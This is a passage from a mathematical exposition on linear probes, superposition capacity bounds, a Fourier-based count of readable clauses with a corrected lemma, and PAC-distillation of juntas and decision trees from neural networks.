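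Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the question and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two variables explained, and here the networks differed. With 1,024 neurons, the share was about 20% for the random network, 78% for a trained one, and 99% for one trained with a penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that reading a variable from a direction along which the activations barely vary takes large coefficients, so the penalty pushes the variable into directions along which they vary more.

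This supports the view that the length of the readout matters more than its existence, although they did not measure τB. But a short coefficient vector doesn't prove that a network was trained. Their theorem applies to functions with a finite norm in a space determined by the random features, and if that norm is small, a short coefficient vector is enough even for an untrained network. The τ-LRH is a claim about which functions can be read out with a short coefficient vector, whatever the reason. Lee and colleagues similarly conclude from the literature on probes that decodability is a matter of degree, because the same information may require very different amounts of data or very different decoders.

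### A probe with a guarantee

Boix-Adserà's linear probe takes a function g with values between −1 and 1, the representation φ, the bounds τ and B, a tolerance ε, a permitted failure probability δ, and a source of random inputs from D. It has three steps:

1. Draw n inputs, run the network on each to obtain φ(x), and compute g(x).
2. Among coefficient vectors of length at most τ, find one whose average squared error on these n inputs is within ε/4 of the smallest possible.
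3. Answer "true" if that error is below a cut-off and "false" otherwise. A cut-off of 3ε/2 works.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the probe answers "true" if some vector of length at most τ has an average squared error of at most ε over the whole distribution, and "false" if every vector of length at most τ has an error of at least 2ε. When the smallest error is between ε and 2ε, it may give either answer. Some gap is unavoidable because no finite sample can reliably distinguish an error of exactly ε from one very slightly larger.

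A function that satisfies the exact τ-LRH has error 0, so it passes with high probability. Passing does not prove that a function satisfies the exact τ-LRH, because a sample cannot rule out errors on rare inputs. If the probe returns "false", a coefficient vector with a larger norm may still represent g.

The second step is ordinary least squares with the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ τ. The problem remains convex because the ball of radius τ is convex. Boix-Adserà solves it with the Frank–Wolfe method. Each step computes the direction in which the error falls fastest, finds the point of the ball furthest in that direction, and moves the current vector part of the way towards it. Each new vector is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so it stays in the ball. By the method's standard convergence bound, about 64(τB)²/ε steps are enough. The time per step grows with m, since each inner product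 has m terms.

The probe needs the limit on ‖w‖ because unrestricted least squares can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, when the network has more activations than the sample has inputs. Without the limit, the test would return "true" for almost any labels. The proof therefore has to show that a short vector with a small error on the sample also has a small error on new inputs.

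### Why the number of activations drops out

For a coefficient vector chosen in advance, the average error on a large sample is close to the true average. But the probe's vector is fitted to the sample, so luck may account for much of its apparent success. When the candidates were clauses, a bound based on their number accounted for this. That bound doesn't work here because a ball contains infinitely many vectors.

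Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Each of the n inputs xᵢ gets a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over these signs, of the largest average of σᵢf(xᵢ) that any function f in the class achieves. A good fit to real labels is unlikely to be luck if the complexity is close to zero, but it is weak evidence of a real pattern if the complexity is large, because some function in the class then matches almost any set of random signs.

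For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ τ, the average to be maximised is w·v/n, where v is the sum of the vectors σᵢφ(xᵢ). Its maximum is τ‖v‖/n, reached when w has length τ and points in the same direction as v. The sum v is the end point of a random walk with n steps, each of length at most B and equally likely to go either way along its own line. The cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, so the expected squared length is at most nB² and the expected length is at most B√n. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most τB/√n.

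The number of activations does not appear in the bound τB/√n, because a random walk of n steps gets no further from its start when there are more dimensions to move in. A lecture from the University of Würzburg derives a slightly tighter bound by replacing B, the maximum length of φ(x), with the root-mean-square length. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) verified the τB/√n bound in the proof-checking language Lean in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*.

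However, B may depend on m. If φ contains a million activations and each can reach 1, then B can be as large as 1,000. A feature with its own dedicated neuron needs a coefficient vector of length only 1, but τB is still 1,000. Sonoda and colleagues also verified a bound that applies when the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is limited instead. For the same feature, this bound replaces 1,000 with √(2 ln 2,000,000), or about 5.4. An assumption that limits this sum would suit features that only a few neurons encode. The τ-LRH limits the ordinary length, which also suits features spread across many neurons.

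### How many samples the bound requires

We need two more facts to get a sample size from the complexity. The probe measures the squared error of its linear outputs. Since |w·φ(x)| is at most τB and |g(x)| is at most 1, the squared error changes at most 2(τB + 1) times as fast as the output. By a standard rule in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), going from outputs to squared errors increases the complexity by at most this factor.

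The other fact is the general theorem that Sonoda and colleagues verified. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average on the sample differs from the true average by at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), for all functions in the class at once. Here b is the largest possible value of the functions, which for these squared errors is (τB + 1)². Together, the two facts limit the difference to

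[4τB(τB + 1) + (τB + 1)²√(2 ln(1/δ))] / √n.

Boix-Adserà's proof allows a total discrepancy of ε/3, of which the optimiser may use ε/4. That leaves ε/12 for sampling. Take τB = 10, the tolerance ε = 1/32 for a clause with two literals, and δ = 0.05. The numerator is then 440 + 296 = 736, and n must be at least (736 × 12 × 32)², or about 80 billion. The table changes one quantity at a time:

| Setting | Sufficient number of samples |
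|---|---|
| τB = 10, ε = 1/32, δ = 0.05 | 80 billion |
| τB = 20 | 1.1 trillion |
| ε = 1/64 | 320 billion |
| δ = 0.0005 | 120 billion |
| 1,000 times as many activations, with B unchanged | 80 billion |

For large τB, the sample size grows roughly with the fourth power of τB. It grows with 1/ε² and only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a much smaller failure probability requires few additional samples.

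The absolute numbers are far too pessimistic to guide practice. This is partly because b is set by the worst case, a squared error of 121 when τB = 10, while the errors that matter are around 0.03. It is also because the theorem covers every vector in the ball and every distribution. The Rademacher complexity is not the main reason, since *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that a closely related lower bound holds for the largest deviation across a class. Boix-Adserà claims only that the sample size is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B, which is all his theorem requires.

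His experiments used a probe that needed much less computation. He fitted each one to 1,000 samples with 100 steps of Adam, a common optimiser, and measured its error on 10,000 further samples. He then kept a set number of clauses with the lowest errors, rather than comparing each error with a fixed cut-off. This procedure does not explicitly limit ‖w‖, so its success is evidence that the relevant functions are easy to read in practice but does not establish a value of τ.

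### Free labels and expensive labels

Even 80 billion examples would require only computing time here. The algorithm probes for functions such as the AND of ¬x₁ and x₈₈₈, which it can evaluate on any input by reading two bits, so it can label every example itself without mistakes. While it searches for clauses, it also generates its own inputs by drawing strings of d random bits, so it doesn't need a dataset.

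Probing for a human concept, by contrast, requires someone to supply labelled examples, because no short program can decide whether a conversation concerns a high-stakes situation. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many examples are needed for three concepts that a developer might want to monitor in a deployed language model: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes read one layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT.

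Checkervarty measured each probe by the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, and considered a probe saturated when doubling the training data added no more than 0.01 to this probability. With prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples, whichever model had written the data. Three of the four probes for harmful replies saturated at 110 to 350. None of the instruction probes saturated below 350, and two were still improving at 590, the largest size in the study.

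These numbers are much smaller than the theoretical bound. They are also smaller than the number of activations in the layer, which is several thousand, so a probe does not need one example per activation. This fits the theory, since training penalized large coefficients and stopped early, and both tend to keep w short. But the comparison is loose, because the probes combined scores across the words of a conversation in a slightly non-linear way, and because ranking examples correctly is easier than predicting a value with small squared error.

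Each concept covered several kinds of conversation, and the differences between concepts came from how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others, which the lemma does not address. Within a single kind, a probe typically achieved half of its eventual improvement with 7 to 11 examples, whichever concept it was learning. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, where 0.5 is chance, but the equivalent score for instruction-following was 0.80. The training data for instruction-following therefore had to include every kind of conversation.

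Boix-Adserà's lemma assumes that the training inputs and the new inputs come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of input missing from the sample. This assumption is easy to satisfy when the inputs are d-bit strings that the algorithm can draw uniformly, but there is no comparable way to draw a random conversation.

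## How many features can be read linearly at once

An algorithm that searches a network for clauses runs thousands of probes, each testing one function, and tries longer clauses whenever one passes. The search stays short only if few clauses can pass, so its running time depends on how many features can be read linearly from a single network. Garg and colleagues show that this number can be exponential when the limit is on the number of neurons, while Boix-Adserà shows that only a modest number of clauses can be read when the limit is on the length of the coefficient vectors. Both results can hold because the features they concern behave very differently.

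### Superposition

A layer with m neurons has room for only m orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more than m features by using directions that are not exactly orthogonal, and called this superposition. Features stored this way can interfere with one another, but the interference stays low if few of them are active on any one input. In a sentence about tax law, for example, the features for dogs, chess and Portuguese grammar are all 0, so they cannot interfere with other features.

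*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two features and one neuron. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the neuron's activation is φ = z₁ − z₂. If at most one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers both, since max(0, φ) equals z₁ and max(0, −φ) equals z₂. If both are active, φ is 0, the same as if neither were. When each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are, because φ varies as much with z₂ as with z₁.

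*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature to within a chosen tolerance, and non-linear if only some other decoder can. If the two features above are each active on 1% of inputs, they are in non-linear superposition when the tolerated share of unexplained variance is between about 1% and 50%. The definition refers to directions rather than neurons because a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, if two features have orthogonal directions and we rotate both by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and the rotation introduces no interference.

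Some combinations of features produce identical activations, so no decoder can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues place three features in a layer of two neurons, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout is exact when only one feature is active. But the three vectors add to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activations as an input with none. Any useful statement about capacity therefore has to include a limit on how many features are active together.

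### The price of a linear readout

Suppose a layer of m neurons stores N features as a sum of vectors, one per feature, and at most k features are non-zero on any input. How large must m be?

If the decoder may be non-linear, the number of neurons needed comes from compressed sensing, a theory of reconstructing signals from few measurements that Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed in the 2000s. Because there are more features than neurons, many lists of feature values could produce the same activations. The decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few non-zero entries. With suitable feature vectors, a constant times k ln(N/k) neurons is enough to recover exactly every list of N feature values with at most k non-zero entries. For a million features with ten active, k ln(N/k) is about 115.

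This decoder solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas a linear probe has to use the same coefficients each time. Garg and colleagues show that, for a fixed tolerance ε, on the order of k² log N neurons are enough to read every feature linearly to within ε, and on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k) are necessary. Linear probes can therefore still read exponentially many features, but the number of neurons they need grows roughly with the square of the number of active features instead of in proportion to it.

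### Nearly orthogonal random vectors

The proof that k² log N neurons are enough uses random vectors. Each feature gets a vector aᵢ with m entries, each set to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip, and the same vector serves as the feature's probe. Every vector has length 1, and the inner product of two different features' vectors is the average of m random signs.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random quantities, says that such an average reaches μ in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of vectors, so the probability that any pair overlaps by μ or more is at most N²exp(−mμ²/2). This is at most one half if

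m ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln N + ln 2).

So for this m, a set of vectors whose overlaps are all below μ must exist. If the activations are φ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, the probe for feature i reads

aᵢ·φ = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features.

That sum has at most k terms. If the feature values lie between −1 and 1, each term is smaller than μ, so the error is below kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, and the required number of neurons becomes (2k²/ε²)(2 ln N + ln 2).

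Take a million features, ten of them active, and ε = 0.5. This tolerance is just small enough for features that are either 0 or 1, because a cut-off at 0.5 then separates the two values. The largest permitted overlap is 0.05, and the formula gives about 22,700 neurons, or 44 features per neuron. The table changes one quantity at a time:

| Setting | Neurons in this construction |
|---|---|
| N = 1 million, k = 10, ε = 0.5 | 22,700 |
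| N = 1 billion | 33,700 |
| k = 20 | 90,600 |
| ε = 0.25 | 90,600 |
| k = 100 | 2.27 million |

Multiplying the number of features by a thousand requires only 50% more neurons. The number of neurons needed depends far more on how many features are active at once. For a million features, the construction saves neurons only if at most 66 are active at once. With 100 active, it needs more neurons than there are features, and it would be simpler to give each feature its own neuron.

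### Why a better design cannot save much

The factor k² comes from the worst-case assumption that all k active features shift a probe's reading in the same direction. One might hope to choose the vectors so that this never happens, especially if the probes can differ from the representation vectors.

With separate probes, a feature's representation vector and its probe can be almost orthogonal, as described earlier. Two extra neurons are enough to produce this in the example above. Appending the entries (3, 0) to every representation vector and (0, 3) to every probe changes no reading, but it lowers the cosine between a feature's own two vectors from 1 to 0.1 and raises the cosine between the representation vectors of different features to about 0.9. The lower bound therefore cannot be proved just by showing that a small space cannot contain N nearly orthogonal vectors.

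The appended entries also make the vectors longer, from 1 to about 3.2. Garg and colleagues show that this is unavoidable because, if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ².

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the N × N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ, the response of feature i's probe to feature j. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1. The matrix has rank at most m, because the vectors have only m entries. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that if an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)), for η between 1/√n and 1/2. Setting η to about ε/k gives the k²/log k in the theorem. So if m is too small, at least one probe must respond to some other feature by more than ε/k.

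One such pair is allowed, since the reading may be off by as much as ε. A contradiction requires a single probe that responds this strongly to k other features, all with the same sign. Garg and colleagues find one by applying Alon's result to every group of N/(4k + 1) features. With a million features and k = 10, each group has about 24,390 members. If m is too small, every group contains an interfering pair.

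Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are at least about 20 million such pairs. Each pair accounts for at least one large entry in the matrix. The matrix has a million rows, so some row has at least 20 large off-diagonal entries, and at least ten of those have the same sign. On an input where exactly ten such features are active, the probe for that row should read 0 but is off by more than 10 × ε/10 = ε.

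The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not determine how far below 22,700 the dimension could be. But it rules out any linear design whose dimension grows in proportion to k, as the dimension does in compressed sensing.

Putting a threshold or a ReLU after the probe does not help much either. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for binary features when the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off. The bound therefore also covers a neuron in the next layer, since it applies an increasing function to a weighted sum. Shi and colleagues' single neuron is not a counterexample, because it fails once two features are active.

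Researchers train sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many rarely active features. The usual design finds each feature with one linear step followed by a simple non-linear function, so Vompa (2026) concludes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that the lower bound limits it too. A transformer can in principle carry out the repeated corrections that non-linear decoding needs, so it could pack features more densely than such an autoencoder can recover. This argument is about capacity and does not show that trained transformers pack features this densely.

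### Typical inputs and typical errors

Both of Garg and colleagues' bounds require one set of vectors to work for every possible combination of k active features. A million features have about 2.8 × 10⁵³ combinations of ten, most of which will never occur in a network. Vompa studies a weaker requirement, in which one combination is fixed before the feature vectors are chosen at random, and asks how many neurons make it likely that every reading is accurate on that combination.

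Reading k active features out of N linearly takes on the order of k log N neurons if a small fraction of combinations may fail. The interference from k random vectors has mixed signs and partly cancels, so its typical size grows with √k. In the worst case it grows with k, which is why the guarantee that covers all combinations has a factor of k². For a million features, ten active, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 1,530 neurons, compared with 22,700 for that guarantee. Averaging over the combinations shows that a single set of vectors works for at least 99% of them when the active features all have the value 1.

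Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. Where failures were rare, their frequency was close to what normally distributed interference would produce. But the result depends on choosing the feature vectors independently of the active features, whereas training can give similar directions to features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December". This overlap helps the network read both features in a text about winter but causes errors in a text about Christmas in July.

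How error is measured makes an even larger difference. Suppose a million features are independent and each is active on one input in 100,000, so that ten are active on average. Shi and colleagues show that for N uncorrelated features with equal variance, any linear readout from m neurons leaves at least the total variance of N − m features unexplained. With 22,700 neurons, a linear readout can therefore explain at most 2.3% of a feature's variance on average, even though the random construction reads every feature to within 0.5 whenever at most ten are active.

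These statements are compatible because the features are rare. A typical reading in the construction is off by about 0.02, which is small compared with 1. But a feature's correct value is almost always 0, so its variance is only 0.00001, and the average squared error of 0.0004 is about 44 times as large. A threshold at 0.5 would remove nearly all of this error, but it is not linear. Exponentially many features are therefore linearly readable only in the sense that a threshold applied to a linear reading can detect them.

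The τ-LRH is stricter, because w·φ(x) must equal the feature exactly. With m activations, at most m linearly independent functions can satisfy it, for the same reason that three features could not be read exactly from two neurons. The exact assumption therefore rules out superposition among linearly independent features. A network that satisfies it for a decision tree with 1,000 leaves must have at least 1,000 activations, since no leaf's AND function is a weighted sum of the others.

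However, this limit is of little use to an algorithm. If φ contains every neuron in a large network, m may be in the millions, and a search that keeps millions of clauses at each stage takes a long time. The limit on the length of the coefficient vectors gives a bound that does not depend on m.

### Writing a clause as a polynomial

From here on, k is again the number of literals in a clause. Boix-Adserà's key lemma bounds the number of k-literal clauses whose AND functions can all pass a probe. The proof uses the Fourier expansion of functions with binary inputs.

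With "true" encoded as +1 and "false" as −1, every function of d Boolean variables is a weighted sum of monomials. Each monomial is the product of a subset of the variables, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁x₃x₇, and the empty subset gives the constant 1. There are 2^d monomials, and their weights are the function's Fourier coefficients.

Monomials behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1 when the inputs are uniformly random. Every monomial except the constant is equally often +1 and −1, so its average is 0. The product of two different monomials is another non-constant monomial, because any variable they share appears squared and x² = 1. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃. The average of the product is therefore 0, while any monomial times itself is 1. This has two consequences:

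- The coefficient of a function g at a monomial is the average of g times that monomial.
- The average of g² is the sum of the squares of all its coefficients. This is Parseval's identity, a version of Pythagoras' theorem for functions.

The expansion of an AND function is easy to write down. The function (1 + x)/2 is 1 if x is true and 0 otherwise, and (1 − x)/2 does the same for ¬x. Multiplying them gives the AND, so the AND of ¬x₁ and x₈₈₈ is

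(1 − x₁)(1 + x₈₈₈)/4 = (1 − x₁ + x₈₈₈ − x₁x₈₈₈)/4.

The AND of k literals has 2^k monomials, each with coefficient 2^−k or −2^−k. The proof needs only the top monomial, the product of all k variables in the clause. Two clauses have the same top monomial only if they contain the same variables.

### Few clauses fit within a small norm

Suppose first that each clause in a collection is exactly a linear function of φ(x), with a coefficient vector of length at most τ, and that no two clauses have the same set of variables. Let E‖φ‖² be the average squared length of φ(x) over uniformly random inputs, which is at most B².

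For a clause S, we can multiply both sides of w·φ(x) = AND_S(x) by the clause's top monomial and average over all inputs. This gives w·v = ±2^−k, where v is the average of φ(x) times the top monomial and ±2^−k is that monomial's coefficient in AND_S. Each entry of v is a Fourier coefficient of one activation.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·v| is at most ‖w‖‖v‖ and hence at most τ‖v‖. So ‖v‖² is at least 4^−k/τ². Every clause in the collection needs a vector v at least this long, and each v belongs to a different monomial. But by Parseval's identity, applied to each activation separately, the squared lengths of these vectors over all monomials add up to E‖φ‖². There can therefore be at most

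4^k τ² E‖φ‖²

clauses with distinct sets of variables. Each set of k variables allows 2^k clauses, since every variable can appear plain or negated, so the total number of clauses is at most 8^k τ² E‖φ‖². Boix-Adserà proves an exact bound by a longer route, comparing two estimates of a determinant, and his result is weaker by a factor of four.

Neither d nor m appears in this bound. If τB = 10, the total is at most 100 × 8^k, which is a tiny fraction of the clauses on 1,000 variables once k exceeds 2:

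| Literals k | Clauses on 1,000 variables | Most that can be readable if τB = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 2.0 million | 6,400 |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 51,200 |
| 4 | 660 billion | 409,600 |
| 5 | 260 trillion | 3.3 million |

For large d, this argument gives nearly the best possible bound. With 1,000 variables, consider a representation that contains the constant 31.6, each variable multiplied by 5.6, and each product of two variables. Its squared length is about 532,000, and every two-literal AND can be read from it exactly with τ² of about 0.0665. The bound then allows about 566,000 pairs of variables, and all 499,500 pairs that exist can be read from this representation.

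In Garg and colleagues' construction, a million features can be read with probes of length 1, but the same τ allows few clauses because clauses are much less sparse. For every pair of variables, exactly one of the four possible clauses is true, so with 1,000 variables, 499,500 two-literal clauses are active on every input. If each had a unit vector orthogonal to the others, φ(x) would have length √499,500, or about 707. If only ten were active, the length would be about 3.2. A limit on τB therefore allows a great many features that are rarely active, but not many short clauses, because each is true on a large share of random inputs.

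The bound depends on the inputs being uniformly random, because otherwise the monomials need not be orthogonal. If all the variables were always equal to each other, every AND of unnegated variables would be the same function, and a single neuron could represent them all. Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by testing clauses on random bit strings, even when the final tree must be accurate on some other distribution.

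### An error in the approximate version

A probe cannot confirm that a function is exactly linear, so the algorithm needs a bound that tolerates some error. Boix-Adserà's lemma, in the text dated May 2024, says that if the average squared error for each clause is at most 2^−(k+2), then there are at most 2^(3k+4) τ² E‖φ‖² clauses. The lemma as stated is false for every k ≥ 2.

For a counterexample with k = 2, let φ(x) = (1, x₁, …, x_d). The AND of x₁ and x₂ is (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4. A linear function of φ can reproduce the first three terms with three coefficients of 1/4, so τ² = 3/16. It misses only x₁x₂/4, so its squared error is always 1/16, which equals the 2^−4 that the lemma allows. The same argument works for every other clause with two literals, with the signs of the coefficients changed as needed.

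With d = 200, there are 79,600 such clauses. The squared length of φ(x) is 201 on every input, so the lemma allows at most 1,024 × 3/16 × 201 = 38,592. The stated bound fails from d = 98 onwards, and a larger constant would not fix this, because the number of clauses grows as d² and the bound only as d. The bound fails in the same way for larger k if φ contains all monomials with fewer than k variables. In each case, the tolerance is loose enough for the representation to omit the top monomial, which the proof depends on.

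The mistake is a missing square in the proof. Boix-Adserà appends each clause's error function to φ as an extra activation, which makes every reading exact, and then applies the exact bound to the longer representation. The idea is sound, but at that step he treats 2^−(k+2) as a limit on the root-mean-square error, whereas in the lemma it limits the mean squared error. For k = 2, the proof needs a mean squared error of at most 1/256, but the lemma allows 1/16.

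A stricter tolerance repairs the lemma. Suppose that the average squared error for each clause is at most 2^−(2k+2). By Parseval's identity, no coefficient of the error function can exceed the square root of that, 2^−(k+1), which is half the size of the AND's top coefficient. The linear readout must therefore have a coefficient of at least 2^−(k+1) at the top monomial. The rest of the short proof goes through with this number in place of 2^−k, and the total number of clauses is at most

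2^(3k+2) τ² E‖φ‖²,

four times the exact bound.

The algorithm therefore needs a smaller tolerance. It runs its probes with ε = 2^−(k+3), which guarantees only that clauses with an error of 2^−(k+2) or more will probably fail. With ε = 2^−(2k+3) instead, the repaired lemma applies to every clause that passes. The clauses of the true tree still pass, because their error is 0 under the exact τ-LRH.

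The stricter test raises the sufficient number of samples by a factor of 4^k, because that number grows with 1/ε². For two literals and τB = 10, the theoretical figure goes from 80 billion to about 1.3 trillion. This factor is polynomial in 2^k, and Boix-Adserà's running time for general distributions is already polynomial in 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. For uniform inputs, the search only has to reach a depth of order log(s/ε), where ε is now the permitted error of the final tree, so the extra factor is polynomial in s/ε. His theorem on decision trees therefore still holds with the same form of running time. The mistake does not affect his experiments, because in them he kept a fixed number of the best-fitting clauses at each stage and did not use the tolerance.

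## Distillation as a learning problem

A limit on the number of readable clauses keeps the search for a decision tree inside a network short. The benefit depends on how hard the tree is to obtain without the τ-LRH. Boix-Adserà treats extracting the tree as one case of PAC-distillation, in which an algorithm converts a model from one class into a nearly equivalent model from another. Much of the theory of PAC-distillation concerns what an algorithm can do with a source model without looking at its activations.

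### A known function and an unknown distribution

PAC-distillation involves a source class F and a target class G, both of which are sets of functions from inputs to labels. The algorithm receives a model f from F and n random inputs from a distribution D. It must output a model g from G such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

for a fresh input x from D. This must hold for every f in F and every distribution D. The only change from PAC-learning is that the algorithm has f itself, whereas a learner has only f's labels on the random inputs:

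| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the distribution D and the function f | the distribution D |
| Known | random inputs x and their labels f(x) | random inputs x and the model f, such as a network's weights |
| Output | a g in G that rarely disagrees with f | a g in G that rarely disagrees with f |

Distilling F into G is never harder than learning F with hypotheses from G, apart from the time it takes to evaluate f. As Le and Weber note, an algorithm that has f can label the random inputs itself and then run any learner on them. It can also query f and inspect its internal parts. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys a related setting called white-box learning, in which the learner receives the program that generates its labelled examples. That program specifies the distribution, which a distillation algorithm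 does not know.

If F and G are the same class, distillation is trivial because the algorithm can return f. It becomes hard when the two classes describe functions in different forms. Suppose each network in F takes 1,000 binary inputs and computes a 3-junta, while G contains the 3-juntas written as three variable names and a truth table with eight rows. Both classes contain the same functions, but nobody can tell which three variables matter by looking at a network's million weights.

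The definition also assumes that some g in G comes close to f, which is often false. No small decision tree computes what a large language model does, for example. Agnostic PAC-distillation therefore compares g with the best available model and requires only that

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε + the smallest error of any model in G.

If the best tree in G disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs and ε is 0.05, then a tree that disagrees on 15% is good enough.

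### Extracting a junta with evaluations alone

If a network computes a k-junta, an algorithm can extract the junta from the network's outputs alone. Boix-Adserà bounds the number of network evaluations by O(k log d + 2^k log(1/δ)) and the computing time by a polynomial in 2^k and d. The algorithm needs no samples from D, and with probability 1 − δ its answer is correct on every input.

In *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Costa (2017) prove the bound for δ up to 1/k. For larger δ, the factor log(1/δ) becomes log k. Their algorithm uses the binary search described earlier, but first groups the variables so that most of the work does not depend on d.

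Suppose the function has d = 1,000 variables, of which k = 5 are relevant. The algorithm randomly puts each variable into one of k³ = 125 bins and gives all variables in a bin the same value. There are ten pairs of relevant variables, and each pair lands in the same bin with probability 1/125, so all five are in different bins with probability at least 92%. The function then depends on only five of the 125 bins. To find them, the algorithm evaluates the function on random settings of the bins and uses binary search between settings with different outputs. It tries all 32 combinations of the five bins' values to fill in the truth table, then searches each of these bins, which contains about eight variables, for the relevant variable. Repeating the grouping with new random bins lowers the probability of failure.

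Bshouty and Costa also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of k log d + 2^k evaluations. Each evaluation returns one bit, and it takes about k log d bits to specify which k variables matter and 2^k bits to specify the truth table. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 4,500 evaluations, ignoring constant factors.

### A fair comparison with learning from examples

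Boix-Adserà compares this result with learning a junta from noisy examples, some of which have wrong labels. Researchers conjecture that learning a junta this way takes at least on the order of d^k steps. They have proved such a bound only for statistical query algorithms, which use estimated averages over the data rather than individual examples.

This comparison changes the noise as well as the type of access, because the examples are noisy and the queries are not. Noise alone can make a large difference. Suppose the junta is the XOR of ten variables out of 1,000. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the ten variables from slightly more than 1,000 random examples. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the equations are inconsistent and this method fails.

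For juntas in general, removing the noise helps much less. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) gives a best known running time of about d^(0.6k) for noiseless, uniformly random examples, or about 10¹⁸ steps for d = 1,000 and k = 10. The exponent is smaller than the conjectured k but still grows in proportion to k.

Vardi's results from November 2026 allow a comparison between learning from queries and learning from examples when neither has noise. Let k = log₂ d, so that 2^k = d and the query algorithm runs in polynomial time. Vardi shows that learning such juntas from noiseless examples takes roughly d^(log d/(log log d)²) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, if the distribution is arbitrary and learning with errors is as hard as experts believe. Learning with errors is a standard cryptographic problem in which an algorithm must tell slightly inaccurate linear equations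 modulo q from random ones. The lower bound holds even if the learner may output a hypothesis of any form.

The proof uses a junta learner to break public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a random bit, so an attacker can produce unlimited examples that pair a ciphertext with its bit. Decryption with the secret key maps each ciphertext to its bit, so a learner that approximates this function well can decrypt new messages. Vardi makes decryption a junta by expanding each ciphertext into tables that list what every possible piece of the key would contribute. The real key determines which entries affect the output, so the junta's relevant variables reveal the key. An attacker able to query the decryption function on arbitrary strings could find those variables by binary search.

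Evaluating a trained model can take much less computation than learning the same function from examples, even without noise. (Vardi leaves open whether juntas are hard to learn from noiseless examples when the inputs are uniformly random.) Boix-Adserà concludes that the results support a "Learn first, distill later" approach, in which most of the computation goes into training a flexible model, and extracting a simpler one from it takes little. Someone still has to train the network, but people who already have it don't have to repeat that computation.

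The junta result also assumes that the network computes a junta on every input. A trained network may match a junta on almost all inputs like those in its training data but differ from it elsewhere. Bshouty and Costa's algorithm gives whole groups of variables the same value, which produces inputs unlike typical random strings, so those differences could cause it to return a wrong answer.

### Why evaluations are not enough for trees

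A k-junta can be written as a decision tree with 2^k leaves that tests the k variables in a fixed order. Converting a decision tree to a junta's truth table usually takes a lot of computation. A tree with 1,000 nodes can test almost 500 different variables, and the truth table of a 500-junta has 2^500 rows, so the junta algorithm is impractical for such a tree.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm for learning trees from examples is slow, and it can return a tree with d^Ω(log s) nodes even when a tree with s nodes fits the data perfectly. For d = s = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ nodes, ignoring constants, which is too many for anyone to read. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, note that since 1989 nobody has found a way to produce smaller trees in comparable time.

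Queries help more if the inputs are uniformly random. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, found an algorithm that returns a tree of size s and is much faster than its predecessors for large s:

| Access to the function | Distribution | Running time for constant ε | Size of the tree returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | any | 2^O(d) | s |
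| Examples | any | d^O(log s) | up to d^O(log s) |
| Examples | uniform | d^O(log s) | s |
| Queries | uniform | poly(d) · s^O(log s) | up to s^O(log s) |
| Queries (Blanc and colleagues) | uniform | poly(d) · s^O(log log s) | s |

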